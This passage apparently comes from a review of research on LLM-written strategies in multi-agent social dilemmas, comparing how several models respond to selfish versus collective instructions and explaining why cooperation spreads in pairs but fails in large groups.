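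The paper's first version also claims that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes than older ones when users put their own gain first. It compares three recent models (Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini) with three older ones (DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B). The evidence is weak because no company appears in both groups, so the comparison can't separate the effect of a model's age from the effects of its maker and size.

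Mistral 7B also did relatively well, but its exploitative strategies were nearly the same as its collective ones. It appeared to resist selfish instructions because it barely followed them. Claude followed both selfish and collective instructions. When all users asked for collective strategies, Claude was the only model that achieved the best possible result in the common pool game at every group size.

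A revised version of the study uses only recent models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, so it can't compare old with new. In one set of simulations, the population achieved 63% of the possible gain in the four-player public goods game, three times as much as in the first version. This makes the original claim harder to defend, but it doesn't prove that newer models do better, because Willis and colleagues also changed the prompts and the selection rule. In groups of 64, however, the population achieved only 4% of the possible gain, so the problem with large groups remained.

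### Why cooperation spreads in pairs and fails in crowds

Zúñiga Bolívar noted the apparent conflict with his own results and left open whether population size or the selection method explains it. Group size, meaning the number of players who share one game, probably explains much of it, and it matters more than population size.

A player can easily punish a defector in a pair, but in a group, as in Li and Shirado's games, punishing one defector hurts everyone else too. Players in larger groups also get back less of what they give. In the public goods game, a player who contributes 1 point recovers 0.5 points in a group of four but only 0.03 in a group of 64.

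Cooperators also need to meet each other. If 5% of the population always defects, a cooperator has an 86% chance of having no defectors among its partners in a group of four, but only a 4% chance in a group of 64. In the Moran experiments, by contrast, a cooperative player still had separate matches with three other non-aggressive players even when eight of the twelve players were aggressive.

The common pool results support this explanation best. With the same written strategies and the same method of selection, collective players won every simulation with groups of four and none with groups of 64. But exploitative players won the public goods game even in groups of four, so group size alone can't explain which players win.

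The length of the games probably contributed. TFT loses the first round to a constant defector, which hardly matters over 1,000 rounds but matters more over 20. Defecting in a known last round is also worth relatively more in a short game.

The two designs also differ in which strategies compete. Each Moran population contained strategies from a single model, so Claude's aggressive players could exploit only Claude's other strategies, which retaliated well. In the larger simulations, Anthropic's exploitative strategies met collective ones written by five other models, some of which were easier to exploit. Zúñiga Bolívar leaves mixed populations to future work, although a real market would almost certainly contain agents from several companies.
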